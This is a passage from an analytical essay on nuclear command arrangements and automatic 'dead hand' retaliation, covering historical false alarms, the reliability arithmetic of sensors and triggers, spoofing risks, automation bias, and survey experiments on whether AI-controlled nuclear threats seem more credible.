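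From February 1961 to July 1990, the US Air Force kept a command aircraft, known as Looking Glass, in the air at all times with a general on board. If an attack destroyed the underground headquarters in Nebraska, the general could take over the surviving forces. From 1967 the crews of such aircraft could also launch land-based missiles by radio. The president or a successor was supposed to order any launch, and the general was to act alone only under authority delegated in advance. Navy aircraft now do much of this work and can also send messages to submarines through a trailing wire antenna several kilometres long.

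An aircraft is hard to target, but it cannot stay in the air indefinitely and might have nowhere to land after a large attack. Since 1990 crews have waited on the ground much of the time. This is cheaper, but they need some warning of an attack to escape.

The Emergency Rocket Communications System protected the US military's ability to send a launch order. It entered service in the early 1960s, and the later version used Minuteman missiles in Missouri with a radio transmitter in place of the warhead. After receiving a valid order, the crew would record it in the transmitter and launch the rocket. The rocket would then broadcast the recording to bombers, submarines and missile crews for up to half an hour. The Air Force retired the system in 1991.

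Perimeter's signal apparently launches missiles directly, whereas the American rocket's signal went to crews, who checked the codes and then had to turn their own keys. The American rocket could broadcast only an order that someone had already given, so it guarded against wrecked transmitters and cables but not against a dead or hesitant president. Launching it was also somewhat risky, because Soviet sensors might have misidentified it as a warhead.

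### Letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister handwrites identical letters to the commanders of the four missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Each letter stays in a safe on board. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgement, and joining an ally's forces. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

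A commander may open the letter only after a series of checks has shown that Britain no longer has a working government. One check is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. These checks resemble Perimeter's test of the lines to the General Staff, but in the British system a naval officer weighs the evidence and can take days to do so.

If the letter orders retaliation, the decision was made in peacetime by a prime minister who may since have died. If it leaves the decision to the commander, it is pre-delegation. Either way, killing the prime minister does not prevent retaliation. The will to retaliate remains uncertain, because the letter might order restraint or the commander might disobey. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, later said that he would have given the order if necessary and could never have forgiven himself.

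Because the letters are secret, a prime minister can bluff. Spies, who Kavka thought might expose a bluff, cannot easily discover what one person has written alone and sealed. A prime minister who thinks retaliation would be wrong can order restraint and still benefit from the threat. The attacker in the earlier game stood to gain 10 and lose 100. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the submarine survives and its commander obeys, that attacker would have to be about 90 per cent sure that the letter ordered restraint before an attack was worthwhile.

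The letters could lead to retaliation against the wrong country. A prime minister writing in peacetime does not know who will attack, and a commander in the Atlantic may not know either. The commander might also mistake a long failure of communications for the destruction of Britain, although the number of checks makes this unlikely.

### What North Korea's 2022 law orders

On 8 September 2022 North Korea adopted a law on its nuclear forces. Under the law, if an enemy attack places the forces' command and control system "in danger", "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance". Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets this as a warning that killing Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, would not stop North Korea from using its weapons. South Korea openly plans to strike the North's missiles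 and leadership in a war, and has practised this with the United States.

North Korea's law sets a much broader condition for retaliation than Perimeter, which required both nuclear explosions and dead telephone lines. The law requires only that an attack endanger the command system, so a conventional missile aimed at a bunker could be enough. Read literally, the law would also allow a strike while Kim was alive and able to give orders.

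In North Korea's law, the word "automatically" probably refers to standing orders. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), published by 38 North, a website about North Korea, notes that the clause sounds like the Soviet Dead Hand, but that the same law also gives people a role. A command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, is to assist him from the decision to its execution. The analysis concludes that Kim would most likely prepare an order in advance for commanders to fire the available weapons from chosen sites at chosen targets, and issue it when he feared an imminent attack. Officers would carry out the plan without reconsidering it, much as American commanders were supposed to do under Furtherance.

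The wording of the condition supports this reading, because a sensor can detect a flash or a tremor, but a person has to judge whether a command system is in danger. Nothing published shows that North Korea has built sensors connected to a launch system. In such a secretive country, that is weak evidence that no such system exists, but a government that wanted to deter an attack on its leader would have good reason to publicize one.

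The analysis on 38 North explains why Kim might prefer a prepared order to the alternatives. Naming a successor to take over the weapons would create a possible rival, who might also decide after Kim's death that holding back was the best way to survive. Giving officers conditional authority would make the forces more responsive, but an officer with poor information might launch by mistake. Kim could limit that risk by delegating authority over short-range weapons only. But any delegation requires him to trust his commanders, and he has replaced them far more often than his father or grandfather did.

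A prepared order keeps Kim Jong Un in control, but an enemy may think it can kill him before he gives the order. He would then have a reason to give it early in a crisis. The order also suits only a single large strike, since nobody would have the authority to limit the response or end the war.

### What has changed since

North Korea has rehearsed the command of its nuclear forces several times since the law passed. State media described a simulated nuclear counterattack in March 2023, and 38 North's *North Korea “Tactical Nuke” Drill* (2023) found the claimed command arrangements similar to American and Soviet ones. 38 North could not verify them but thought them within North Korea's capacity. In April 2024 the country tested what it called a "nuclear trigger", which Arms Control Association's *North Korea Pledges Nuclear Buildup* describes as a command system for switching rocket launchers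 from conventional to nuclear shells. A drill in May 2025 again tested command and mobilisation, according to Arms Control Association's *North Korea Conducts Nuclear Strike Drill*. These exercises show units practising how to receive and carry out orders, and none of the reports describes a launch without an order.

North Korea amended its constitution in March 2026. Article 89 now gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and says that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation, according to the text quoted in *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026). South Korea released the document in May. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reported that the North posted the full text itself in November.

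Some news reports, such as ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* (2026), said that the constitution now required an automatic launch if Kim died. However, the clause ARY News cites comes from the nuclear policy law and closely matches the 2022 wording. Park Won-gon, a South Korean professor quoted in Kwon's *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers* (2026), suggested that the new framework could let a response proceed automatically if Kim was unable to decide. Article 89 lets Kim delegate the decision to other people, but it does not say that a response could proceed automatically.

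Analysts disagree about how new North Korea's permission to delegate nuclear command is. The Institute for the Study of War calls it the country's first mention of delegation in its nuclear command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) argues that the article only publicises older plans and that the 2022 law already contained devolved authority. However, the earlier 38 North analysis found nothing in that law about passing launch authority to a successor, and the clauses it quotes support that reading. The public permission to delegate appears to be new, though the planning behind it may well be old.

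The change also suits a larger and more scattered arsenal. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) gives an estimate of 60 to 100 weapons. Missile units that hide in remote areas are harder to destroy but also easier to cut off from Kim, and the Institute for the Study of War sees this as one reason to allow delegation. The institute adds that no outsider knows whether he would delegate. If he did, North Korea would move away from automation and closer to Eisenhower's approach of delegating launch authority.

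### Always and never

Every one of these arrangements has to satisfy the always/never rule, but they divide the risk between its two halves in different ways.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What could prevent a justified launch | What could cause a wrongful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines under central orders | The leader | No order gets through | A disloyal or deceived crew |
| American pre-delegation | A senior commander | The commander dies or refuses | The commander misjudges a loss of contact |
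| Airborne command post | The president, a successor or a general | The aircraft runs out of fuel or is caught on the ground | A general exceeds the authority given |
| Emergency rockets | Whoever gave the order | Nobody gave one | A forged order reaches many crews at once |
| Letters of last resort | The prime minister in advance, or the commander | The letter orders restraint | The commander wrongly concludes that Britain has fallen |
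| North Korea's prepared order | Kim in advance | Kim dies before issuing it, or officers disobey | Officers treat a limited attack as the start of a decapitation strike |

In the 1960s and 1970s the United States added coded locks to more of its nuclear weapons, so that whoever held a weapon could not use it without permission. According to Blair, the Air Force disliked anything that might delay a launch and kept the locks on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied this.

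A better design can sometimes make retaliation more certain and a wrongful launch less likely. Suppose that each authorised person has a 50 per cent chance of surviving an attack and remaining in contact with the forces, and a one-in-a-thousand chance over some period of wrongly ordering a launch. If these chances are independent, the results are as follows.

| Who may order a launch | Chance that an order is possible after an attack | Chance of a wrongful order |
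|---|---|---|
| One leader | 50% | 0.1% |
| Any one of seven people | 99% | 0.7% |
| Any two of seven people together | 94% | 0.002% |

If any one of seven people can order retaliation, it is nearly certain, but the chance of a wrongful order is seven times what it is with one leader. Requiring two of them to agree makes retaliation slightly less certain and a wrongful order far less likely than with one leader. However, the same false alarm could deceive all seven, so a wrongful order is more likely than this calculation implies. Two survivors would also need to be able to talk to each other before they could retaliate.

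Sole launch authority offers no protection against the person who holds it. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Finger on the Nuclear Button* (2019) opens with Richard Nixon telling congressmen in 1973 that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. It also quotes the political scientist George Quester, who asked whether the United States had left the president "too uncontrolled" in trying to balance deterrence against control of the military. More bunkers and aircraft make any presidential order more certain to arrive, including an irrational one.

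### Where an automatic trigger would add something

A country with submarines and trusted deputies is in much the same position as the Soviet Union in the earlier example, where removing Perimeter's duty officers added no deterrence because the attacker was already deterred. Automating retaliation would create a risk of false triggers without preventing any attack by this opponent.

Suppose a country's missiles are easy to destroy and only its leader can order their use, with s at 0.3, c at 0.2 and w, the will to retaliate, at 0.9. The chance of retaliation is about 5 per cent, which is below the 9 per cent or so needed to deter the same attacker. A machine that fired nine times out of ten if the weapons survived would raise it to 27 per cent. A deputy who was as willing to fire as the leader and had a 90 per cent chance of surviving in contact with the forces would raise it to 24 per cent.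 The machine therefore adds much only if the leader has nobody to trust with the weapons.

An automated system that launches only after detecting explosions cannot fire missiles that the first strike has already destroyed. A country with vulnerable missiles would therefore be tempted to let the system launch on warning of an attack, or in response to a danger defined as loosely as in North Korea's law. Either choice would make a mistaken launch more likely.

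A real dead-hand machine would be more useful to Kim than the prepared orders his law seems to describe, because those orders depend on officers he may not trust. An officer can block a standing order by doing nothing after Kim is dead. Some of the same officers would have to maintain the machine and could sabotage it, but sabotage takes preparation and might be discovered in peacetime.

North Korea may prefer to make its weapons harder to destroy. In September 2026 Kim commissioned a destroyer and said it should strike back "once ordered". Gulf News' *North Korea vows nuclear-armed navy as US ally drills open* quotes an analyst who thinks a submarine with ballistic missiles may follow. Such a submarine would be of limited use to a leader who shares no authority, because Kim would have to let a crew beyond his reach decide when to fire, or accept that his death could leave it waiting for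 an order.

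## How likely is an automatic trigger to fire by mistake or by deception?

No government has published an error rate for an automatic retaliation system. The closest evidence is the record of the warning systems that would supply its data, which have falsely reported nuclear attacks several times since 1960. People still had to decide whether to launch, so these false alarms can be used to examine how an automatic system would have responded to the same reports.

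### Five false alarms

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack. According to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015), the report reached NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command responsible for missile warning, with a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent. The radar had picked up its own signals bouncing off the rising moon, which its designers had not anticipated. NORAD followed its procedure and called Greenland to have the radar checked, according to Scripps News' *That One Time The Moon Nearly Sparked Nuclear War*. Accounts differ on whether the check was calm or there was a "sense of panic".

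On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, along with the president's airborne command post, which did not have the president aboard. Officers then checked the raw data from satellites and radars and found no missiles. The alarm lasted six minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

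Most accounts of NORAD's false attack warning blame someone who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

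On 3 June 1980 a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more eighteen seconds later. Bomber crews started their engines. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, traced the fault to a chip in NORAD's communications equipment. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip had turned some of the zeros into 2s. Officers decided within minutes that the data were false because no sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, it happened again and sent the crews back to their aircraft.

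According to Robert Gates, one of these alarms led an aide to wake Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. The aide called again to report 2,200, and a third call cancelled the alarm a minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president. Gates linked the calls to the 1979 training tape, while Kimball (2019) dates them to June 1980. June seems more likely because that alarm began at about 2.26 a.m. in Washington, whereas Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, puts the start of the 1979 alarm shortly before 9 a.m. A chip that turned zeros into 2s could also easily have produced the number 2,200, and *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a military talking paper, lists sudden counts of 200 and 2,000.

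The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from satellites that had only recently entered service. They watched American missile fields at a shallow angle, towards the edge of the earth, to avoid reflected sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the sun, high clouds over a missile base in Montana and one satellite happened to line up, so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The system reported five launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles and judged the alarm false.

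On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising from an island off Norway. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, but its last stages separated at heights and speeds much like those of an American Trident missile. Although it was flying away from Russia, it crossed the path that missiles from the American Midwest would take to Moscow, so it might have carried a warhead meant to explode at high altitude and blind the radars. President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase connecting him to his military advisers. According to Forden and colleagues, the Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

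### What would a machine have done?

A warning trigger might have fired in all of these cases, depending on its design, but a detonation trigger would not have fired in any of them because nothing exploded.

| Alarm | Duration | What ended it | Would a warning trigger have fired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, 1960 | Unknown | Staff checked the radar | Yes, if it relied on that radar |
| Simulated attack, 1979 | About 6 minutes | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Yes, if it read NORAD's display instead of the sensors |
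| Faulty chip, 1980 | Minutes, with repeats | Sensors showed nothing and the displays disagreed | Yes, if it accepted NORAD's messages without checking them |
| Sunlight, 1983 | Probably under 10 minutes | Petrov judged it false, and no missiles came | Yes, if five launches seen by satellite were enough |
| Research rocket, 1995 | About 10 minutes | The rocket flew away, and satellites probably showed no launches from American silos | Yes, if one suspicious track on radar was enough |

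The detonation trigger's clean record is a good reason to prefer it, but such triggers have been tested less thoroughly than missile warning systems, which are in daily use. Perimeter's detonation sensors, for example, were supposed to stay off in peacetime. Detonation sensors can also give unclear results. In September 1979 an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion, and experts still disagree about whether it was one.

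Petrov made the right judgement in 1983, but he had no authority to launch anything, and popular accounts often overstate his role by crediting the escape to him alone. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone automatically to the General Staff, whose officers seem to have been calling him for more information. Soviet leaders would still have had to believe the warning and order an attack. Petrov's refusal to confirm it made that less likely, though nobody can say by how much.

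Forden finds that in the other cases (1979, 1980 and 1995), officials decided not to respond because satellites showed no massive attack. A machine could have applied the same check. If it had required both satellites and radars to detect an attack before it fired, it would not have fired in any of these cases. It would also have waited in 1983, since Soviet radars could not detect missiles until they rose over the horizon.

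A rule that required satellites to confirm a radar warning would have left Russia somewhat less protected in 1995. Its satellites watched the American silos but could not see launches from submarines in the Atlantic, so a machine following the rule would have ignored a real Trident attack. Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would not begin with only five missiles has a similar weakness. A programmer could easily have written it as a rule, but an enemy who learned of the rule could have launched five missiles first, and the machine would have treated them as a false alarm.

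People are most useful when something goes wrong that the designers did not foresee. The designers of the Thule radar had not accounted for the moon, and no rule written before June 1980 covered a chip that put 2s in test messages. The officers on duty noticed that the numbers made no sense. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the human part correctly evaluated it" and that the United States had been nowhere near nuclear war. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a GAO audit for Congress, said that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both may be right. Neither side had been about to launch after the 1979 alarm, but the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a secret complaint about the danger, and Washington's reply offended Moscow.

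Each failure led to repairs, but the next failure had a different cause. After 1979 NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million so that simulated attacks could not reach the live system. A failed chip caused the next false alarm, about seven months after the first. GAO later testified that NORAD had addressed known faults but that false events "have not stopped".

### Why most alarms would be false

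Even an accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and the system detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a billion days, there would be about 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

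One false alarm in 10,000 days is one in 27 years, a lower rate than the American warning system achieved. Hart and Goldwater report that in 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 147 conferences to assess possible threats to North America, or one every three or four days. Four of these events led to a second conference with more senior officers, and none led to the final kind, which would have included the president. A machine that fired whenever the second kind of conference met would have fired four times in those eighteen months. Nobody would set the threshold that low, but the example shows how much the error rate depends on it.

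A less sensitive system would raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks, and even rare false alarms could outnumber attacks. In the example, engineers would have to cut false alarms to about one day in a million, or roughly once in 2,800 years, before an alarm was as likely to be real as false. That rate is too low for them to confirm by watching the system run.

An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis. If the chance of an attack that day is one in a thousand, and false alarms are no more frequent than usual, an alarm is about 91 per cent likely to be real. It would be reasonable to take such an alarm much more seriously, which is why a false one would be so dangerous. Crises may also produce more false alarms, because both sides move forces and run equipment in unusual ways. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, the chance that the alarm was real would fall to about 50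 per cent. A machine programmed with peacetime figures would give too little weight to an alarm in a crisis. Using crisis figures instead would require somebody to decide when the crisis had begun.

### When a second sensor helps

The obvious remedy is to require two sensors to agree. Suppose the second sensor has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, so a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. Both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, and both will detect a real attack 98 per cent of the time. When both report an attack, it is about 99 per cent likely to be real.

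That enormous improvement depends on independence. If something that deceives the first sensor sometimes deceives the second as well, the benefit shrinks quickly.

| System | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 day in 10,000 | 1% |
| Two sensors, a tenth of false alarms shared | 1 day in 100,000 | 9% |
| Two sensors, a hundredth shared | 1 day in a million | 49% |
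| Two sensors, independent errors | 1 day in 100 million | 99% |

Adding a third sensor hardly helps if the same thing can cause a false reading in all three. This is why the United States uses infrared satellites and radars together. Sunlight can look like a missile's exhaust to a satellite, but it does not produce a radar track. The Soviet Union apparently responded to Petrov's alarm the next year by placing another satellite where it could view the American silos from a different angle, so that sunlight would be unlikely to blind both at once.

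Different sensors can still share an error when they observe a real event that resembles an attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine area near the Kuril Islands during troop training, and the possible paths of one appeared to reach the United States. Satellites could detect that missile's hot exhaust and radars could detect its solid body without either being faulty. The mistake would have been about where the missile was going and why.

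The sensors may also feed the same computer. The simulated attack of 1979 and the false numbers of 1980 entered the system at a point beyond the sensors, so extra radars would not have prevented either. The remedy was to compare NORAD's messages with data directly from the sensors. Before June 1980, a duty officer at Strategic Air Command was supposed to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack. Afterwards, he usually had to make this comparison first.

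A single event can also satisfy more than one condition of a detonation trigger. A strong earthquake shakes the ground and may cut telephone lines, so it could meet two conditions that seem unrelated. A radiation sensor would help, because earthquakes do not normally produce radiation.

### A small risk over many years

A retaliatory machine might remain in service for decades. If the yearly chance of a false trigger is q, the chance of at least one in n years is

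1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A machine with a 1 per cent chance of misfiring each year has about a 39 per cent chance of misfiring at least once in 50 years. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is about 5 per cent. If two hostile countries each had a machine with a 1 per cent yearly risk, and the risks were independent, there would be about a 63 per cent chance of at least one misfiring in 50 years.

A machine that fired at every alarm from the single sensor in the earlier example would have an 84 per cent chance of a false launch in 50 years. With two sensors, the chance would be 17 per cent if they shared a tenth of their false alarms and about 0.02 per cent if their errors were independent. These figures assume a constant risk, whereas real machines age and engineers repair them, but they show why a government should not judge the danger by a single year without a false launch.

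Even fifty years without a false launch would be very weak evidence that an automatic system is safe. A system with a 1 per cent risk of false launch each year would still have a 61 per cent chance of lasting that long without one, compared with 95 per cent if the yearly risk were 0.1 per cent.

### How reliable would the machine have to be?

A defender might accept some risk of a false trigger in return for fewer attacks. Let a be the yearly chance of an attack without the machine, and b the yearly chance with it. H is now the harm to the defender from an attack that goes unanswered, and R the harm from an attack that the machine answers. The machine adds a yearly chance q of a false trigger, which would do harm D. It reduces the defender's expected losses only if

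aH > qD + bR

In the earlier game the defender lost 50 in an unanswered attack and 80 in an answered one. Suppose the defender also loses 80 after a false trigger, because the other side fires back. If the machine cuts the yearly chance of attack from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the left side is 0.02 × 50 = 1 and bR is 0.001 × 80 = 0.08. The expected loss from false triggers must then be less than 0.92, so q must stay below 0.92/80, or 1.15 per cent.

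The single sensor, with one false alarm in 10,000 days, would exceed this limit at about 3.6 per cent a year, but two sensors that shared a tenth of their false alarms would meet it at about 0.36 per cent. A defender at the limit would be accepting a 44 per cent chance of a false launch within 50 years because the chance of an attack over the same period would otherwise be 64 per cent.

The answer depends mainly on a, the yearly chance of attack without the machine, which nobody knows. If existing forces already keep a down to 0.2 per cent and the machine halves it, q, the yearly chance of a false trigger, must stay below 0.025 per cent, or one in 4,000 years. The base-rate example used a one-in-a-million daily chance of attack, which is about 0.04 per cent a year. At that level, q would have to stay below about 0.023 per cent even if the machine prevented every attack.

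The machine also makes each remaining attack worse for the victim, who suffers 80 instead of 50. With these figures, the defender can tolerate false triggers only if b is less than five-eighths of a. A machine that prevented only a third of attacks would leave the defender worse off even if it never misfired. Under the attacker's inequality, an enemy that fears a misfire may have more reason to strike the machine first, so b may fall less than the designers hope.

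The calculation so far counts only the effects on the defender. In the earlier game, retaliation caused the attacker a net loss of 100. If the defender counts that loss too, D and R both become 180, and the limit on q in the first example falls from 1.15 per cent to about 0.46 per cent. Counting the harm to countries downwind would lower the limit further.

### Deliberate deception

Spoofing means feeding a system false signs of an attack or of who is responsible for it. The deceiver might imitate what the sensors look for, or alter data on the way from the sensors to the computer. Calculations that assume sensors fail independently do not apply, because the deceiver will try to make them all wrong at the same time. Unlike an accident, spoofing can also be timed, and the deceiver will probably wait for a crisis, when a false report is easiest to believe.

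If a machine protects country A against country B, B has little reason to trick it into firing, because the missiles would be aimed at B. B would gain more by hiding a real attack, or by causing so many false alarms that A switched the machine off. Hart and Goldwater raised a related worry about people, asking whether officers who had correctly dismissed stray data in 1980 could have recognised a real attack that followed it.

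A third party might want A and B to ruin each other. Cold War strategists called a war started this way "catalytic". The third party could be a weaker rival hoping to inherit the influence of both, a government whose enemy is about to defeat it, or a group that wants destruction for its own sake. It would not need weapons able to destroy A or B, because A and B would use their own on each other. To deceive a machine whose decision no human can veto, it would only have to meet the conditions in the program, whereas evidence meant to deceive human leaders would have to hold up after they questioned it and telephoned each other.

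Most countries would also have strong reasons not to try. Fallout and hunger from a large nuclear war could kill their own people, and either A or B might discover who was responsible before firing all its missiles. These reasons matter less to someone who expects to die anyway. Automation may make the attempt more likely to succeed, though it does not create the motive.

A state deters an enemy by announcing the machine, but a third party can learn from the same announcement which signals to fake. Keeping the sensors secret would help only as long as no spy or former employee revealed them.

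A detonation trigger is harder to deceive than a warning trigger because light, blast, radiation and ground tremors are difficult to imitate together at several places. Someone who controlled the computer, however, would not need to imitate any of them. Better sensors also would not help if a third party smuggled a real nuclear weapon into a city and exploded it. The sensors would correctly detect the explosion, but the machine could still fire at the wrong country. Kahn's threshold of five explosions would offer some protection.

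Fear of interference may also lead governments towards automation. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer reported on war games in which 580 players, working in teams, managed a crisis between two fictional nuclear states. The researchers varied whether a team knew of a cyber vulnerability in its own nuclear command, and whether it could exploit one in the enemy's.

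The researchers had considered whether frightened teams would rush to use nuclear weapons before losing control of them. Knowing about a vulnerability gave teams no immediate incentive to do so. The greater danger came from teams that had an exploit, because overconfidence in it encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. The vulnerability also had the secondary effect of encouraging teams to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it.

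Players in a game do not risk their own cities, so the results are weak evidence of how often real governments would make these choices. But it is easy to see why a government that doubts its communications would want forces that can act without them. If it automates those forces because it fears hackers, it gives the hackers a more valuable target and removes the people who might notice that something is wrong.

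### When operators trust the machine

Keeping a person in charge of the final step helps less if that person believes whatever the machine reports, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Operators may act on a false report without looking for evidence against it, or miss a danger because the machine has not reported it.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was apparently not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot shot down an American Navy jet, killing its pilot.

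Among the several causes that the British inquiry found for the Tornado's loss, the software's description of a radar-homing missile was too broad for the threat Iraq posed, and the crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general, with too little on identifying false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It would be unfair to blame the deaths on lazy operators, since they did much as their training and equipment had prepared them to do.

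The base-rate problem applied here too. Iraq fired very few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war with some sixty Patriot units watching. The board estimated that this gave the units millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even a tiny error rate was likely to kill somebody.

A human veto acts as another sensor, and it helps to the extent that its errors are independent of the machine's. Petrov could draw on his own expectation of how a war would begin, which the satellites did not measure. An operator who sees only the machine's conclusion has little basis for disagreeing with it. The earlier veto example assumed that a person would stop nine in ten mistaken launches, which cut the risk from 0.02 to 0.002. If automation bias led the person to stop only half of them, the risk would be 0.01, five times as high.

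Frequent false alarms can make officers complacent. After the November 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he was disturbed by the "complacency" with which officials handled them. Forden notes that many officers took the June 1980 alarm less seriously than the November one. The June alarm was indeed false, but an officer who has learned to dismiss alarms may also dismiss a real one. Repeated false alarms would not make a machine complacent, which is an advantage if its program is sound.

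### When machines react to each other

If two enemies both automate retaliation, each system may react to what the other does. Neither designer can test how the systems interact, because neither has access to both programs. Financial markets are the best-studied example of such interactions.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with American share prices already falling, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by the two American market regulators, the program sold at a pace of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and rapidly traded them back and forth with each other. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the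 loss within about twenty minutes.

The selling program treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. That is usually true, but that day much of the volume came from other machines trading the same contracts with each other. Deception may also have contributed. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to spoofing, which in markets means placing orders one intends to cancel. Prosecutors said his orders had helped cause the crash, though economists dispute how much they mattered.

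Nuclear forces could produce a similar loop. In 1980 journalists asked Pentagon officials what would happen if Soviet duty officers saw American forces go on alert because of a false alarm. According to the National Security Archive, one official would not rule out a "chain reaction" and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. If an American machine started bomber engines at the first warning, a Soviet machine might treat this as evidence of an attack and respond, which would then seem to confirm the American warning. Each side's sensors would be correctly detecting the other side's activity, so their agreement would be no evidence that an attack had begun.

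The futures market stopped falling after an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. A machine that launches on warning has little time to pause, but a detonation trigger connected to submarines could wait for hours. During that time, surviving leaders could cancel the launch, which nobody can do once the missiles have left.

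## Do people find automated threats more believable?

An automatic device deters only people who believe it exists and would fire. Schelling's theory of commitment implies that they should believe a machine more readily than a leader, because a machine cannot have second thoughts. There is little historical evidence either way, since the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested the idea with three survey experiments in Britain, two on members of the public and one on Members of Parliament. The two political scientists preregistered the experiments, recording their predictions before they collected any answers.

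Schwartz and Horowitz were interested in nuclear threats that support aggression, which have a poor record. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, and sceptics of nuclear blackmail cite the war that followed as a failure. A government that threatens nuclear war over somebody else's territory has an obvious reason not to go through with it. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that this would not affect a computer's decision unless someone had programmed the computer to consider it.

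### The scenario and the three threats

The scenario takes place in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Putin then makes one of three threats.

- *Ambiguous.* He warns NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them. Russian radars and satellites could detect either, but he does not mention nuclear weapons.
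- *Human-controlled.* He threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO missiles or strike aircraft. He would make the final decision himself. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order to his military.
- *Automated.* He makes the same nuclear threat and announces that artificial intelligence will carry it out automatically if Russia's sensors detect missiles or strike aircraft. A computer would make the final decision. The intelligence agencies confirm the order and add that the system is on.

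The researchers measured credibility by asking people for the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. They measured effectiveness by asking people how strongly they supported or opposed Britain crossing it with its allies, on a seven-point scale. The comparison between the human-controlled and automated threats matters most because both are explicitly nuclear, but only the automated threat takes the decision away from Putin.

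### Results from the public

In September 2023, the researchers recruited 800 British citizens for the first study through the survey platform Prolific, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. Everyone read the ambiguous threat and answered the questions, then read one of the two nuclear threats, picked at random, and answered again.

Naming nuclear weapons made a large difference. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier draft of the paper, reported that 35 per cent of people thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the ambiguous threat was defied, compared with 56 per cent for the two nuclear threats. Support for crossing the line was 54 per cent under the ambiguous threat and 45 per cent under the nuclear ones. People who read the nuclear threats were also less willing to help Estonia by military means that Putin had not forbidden.

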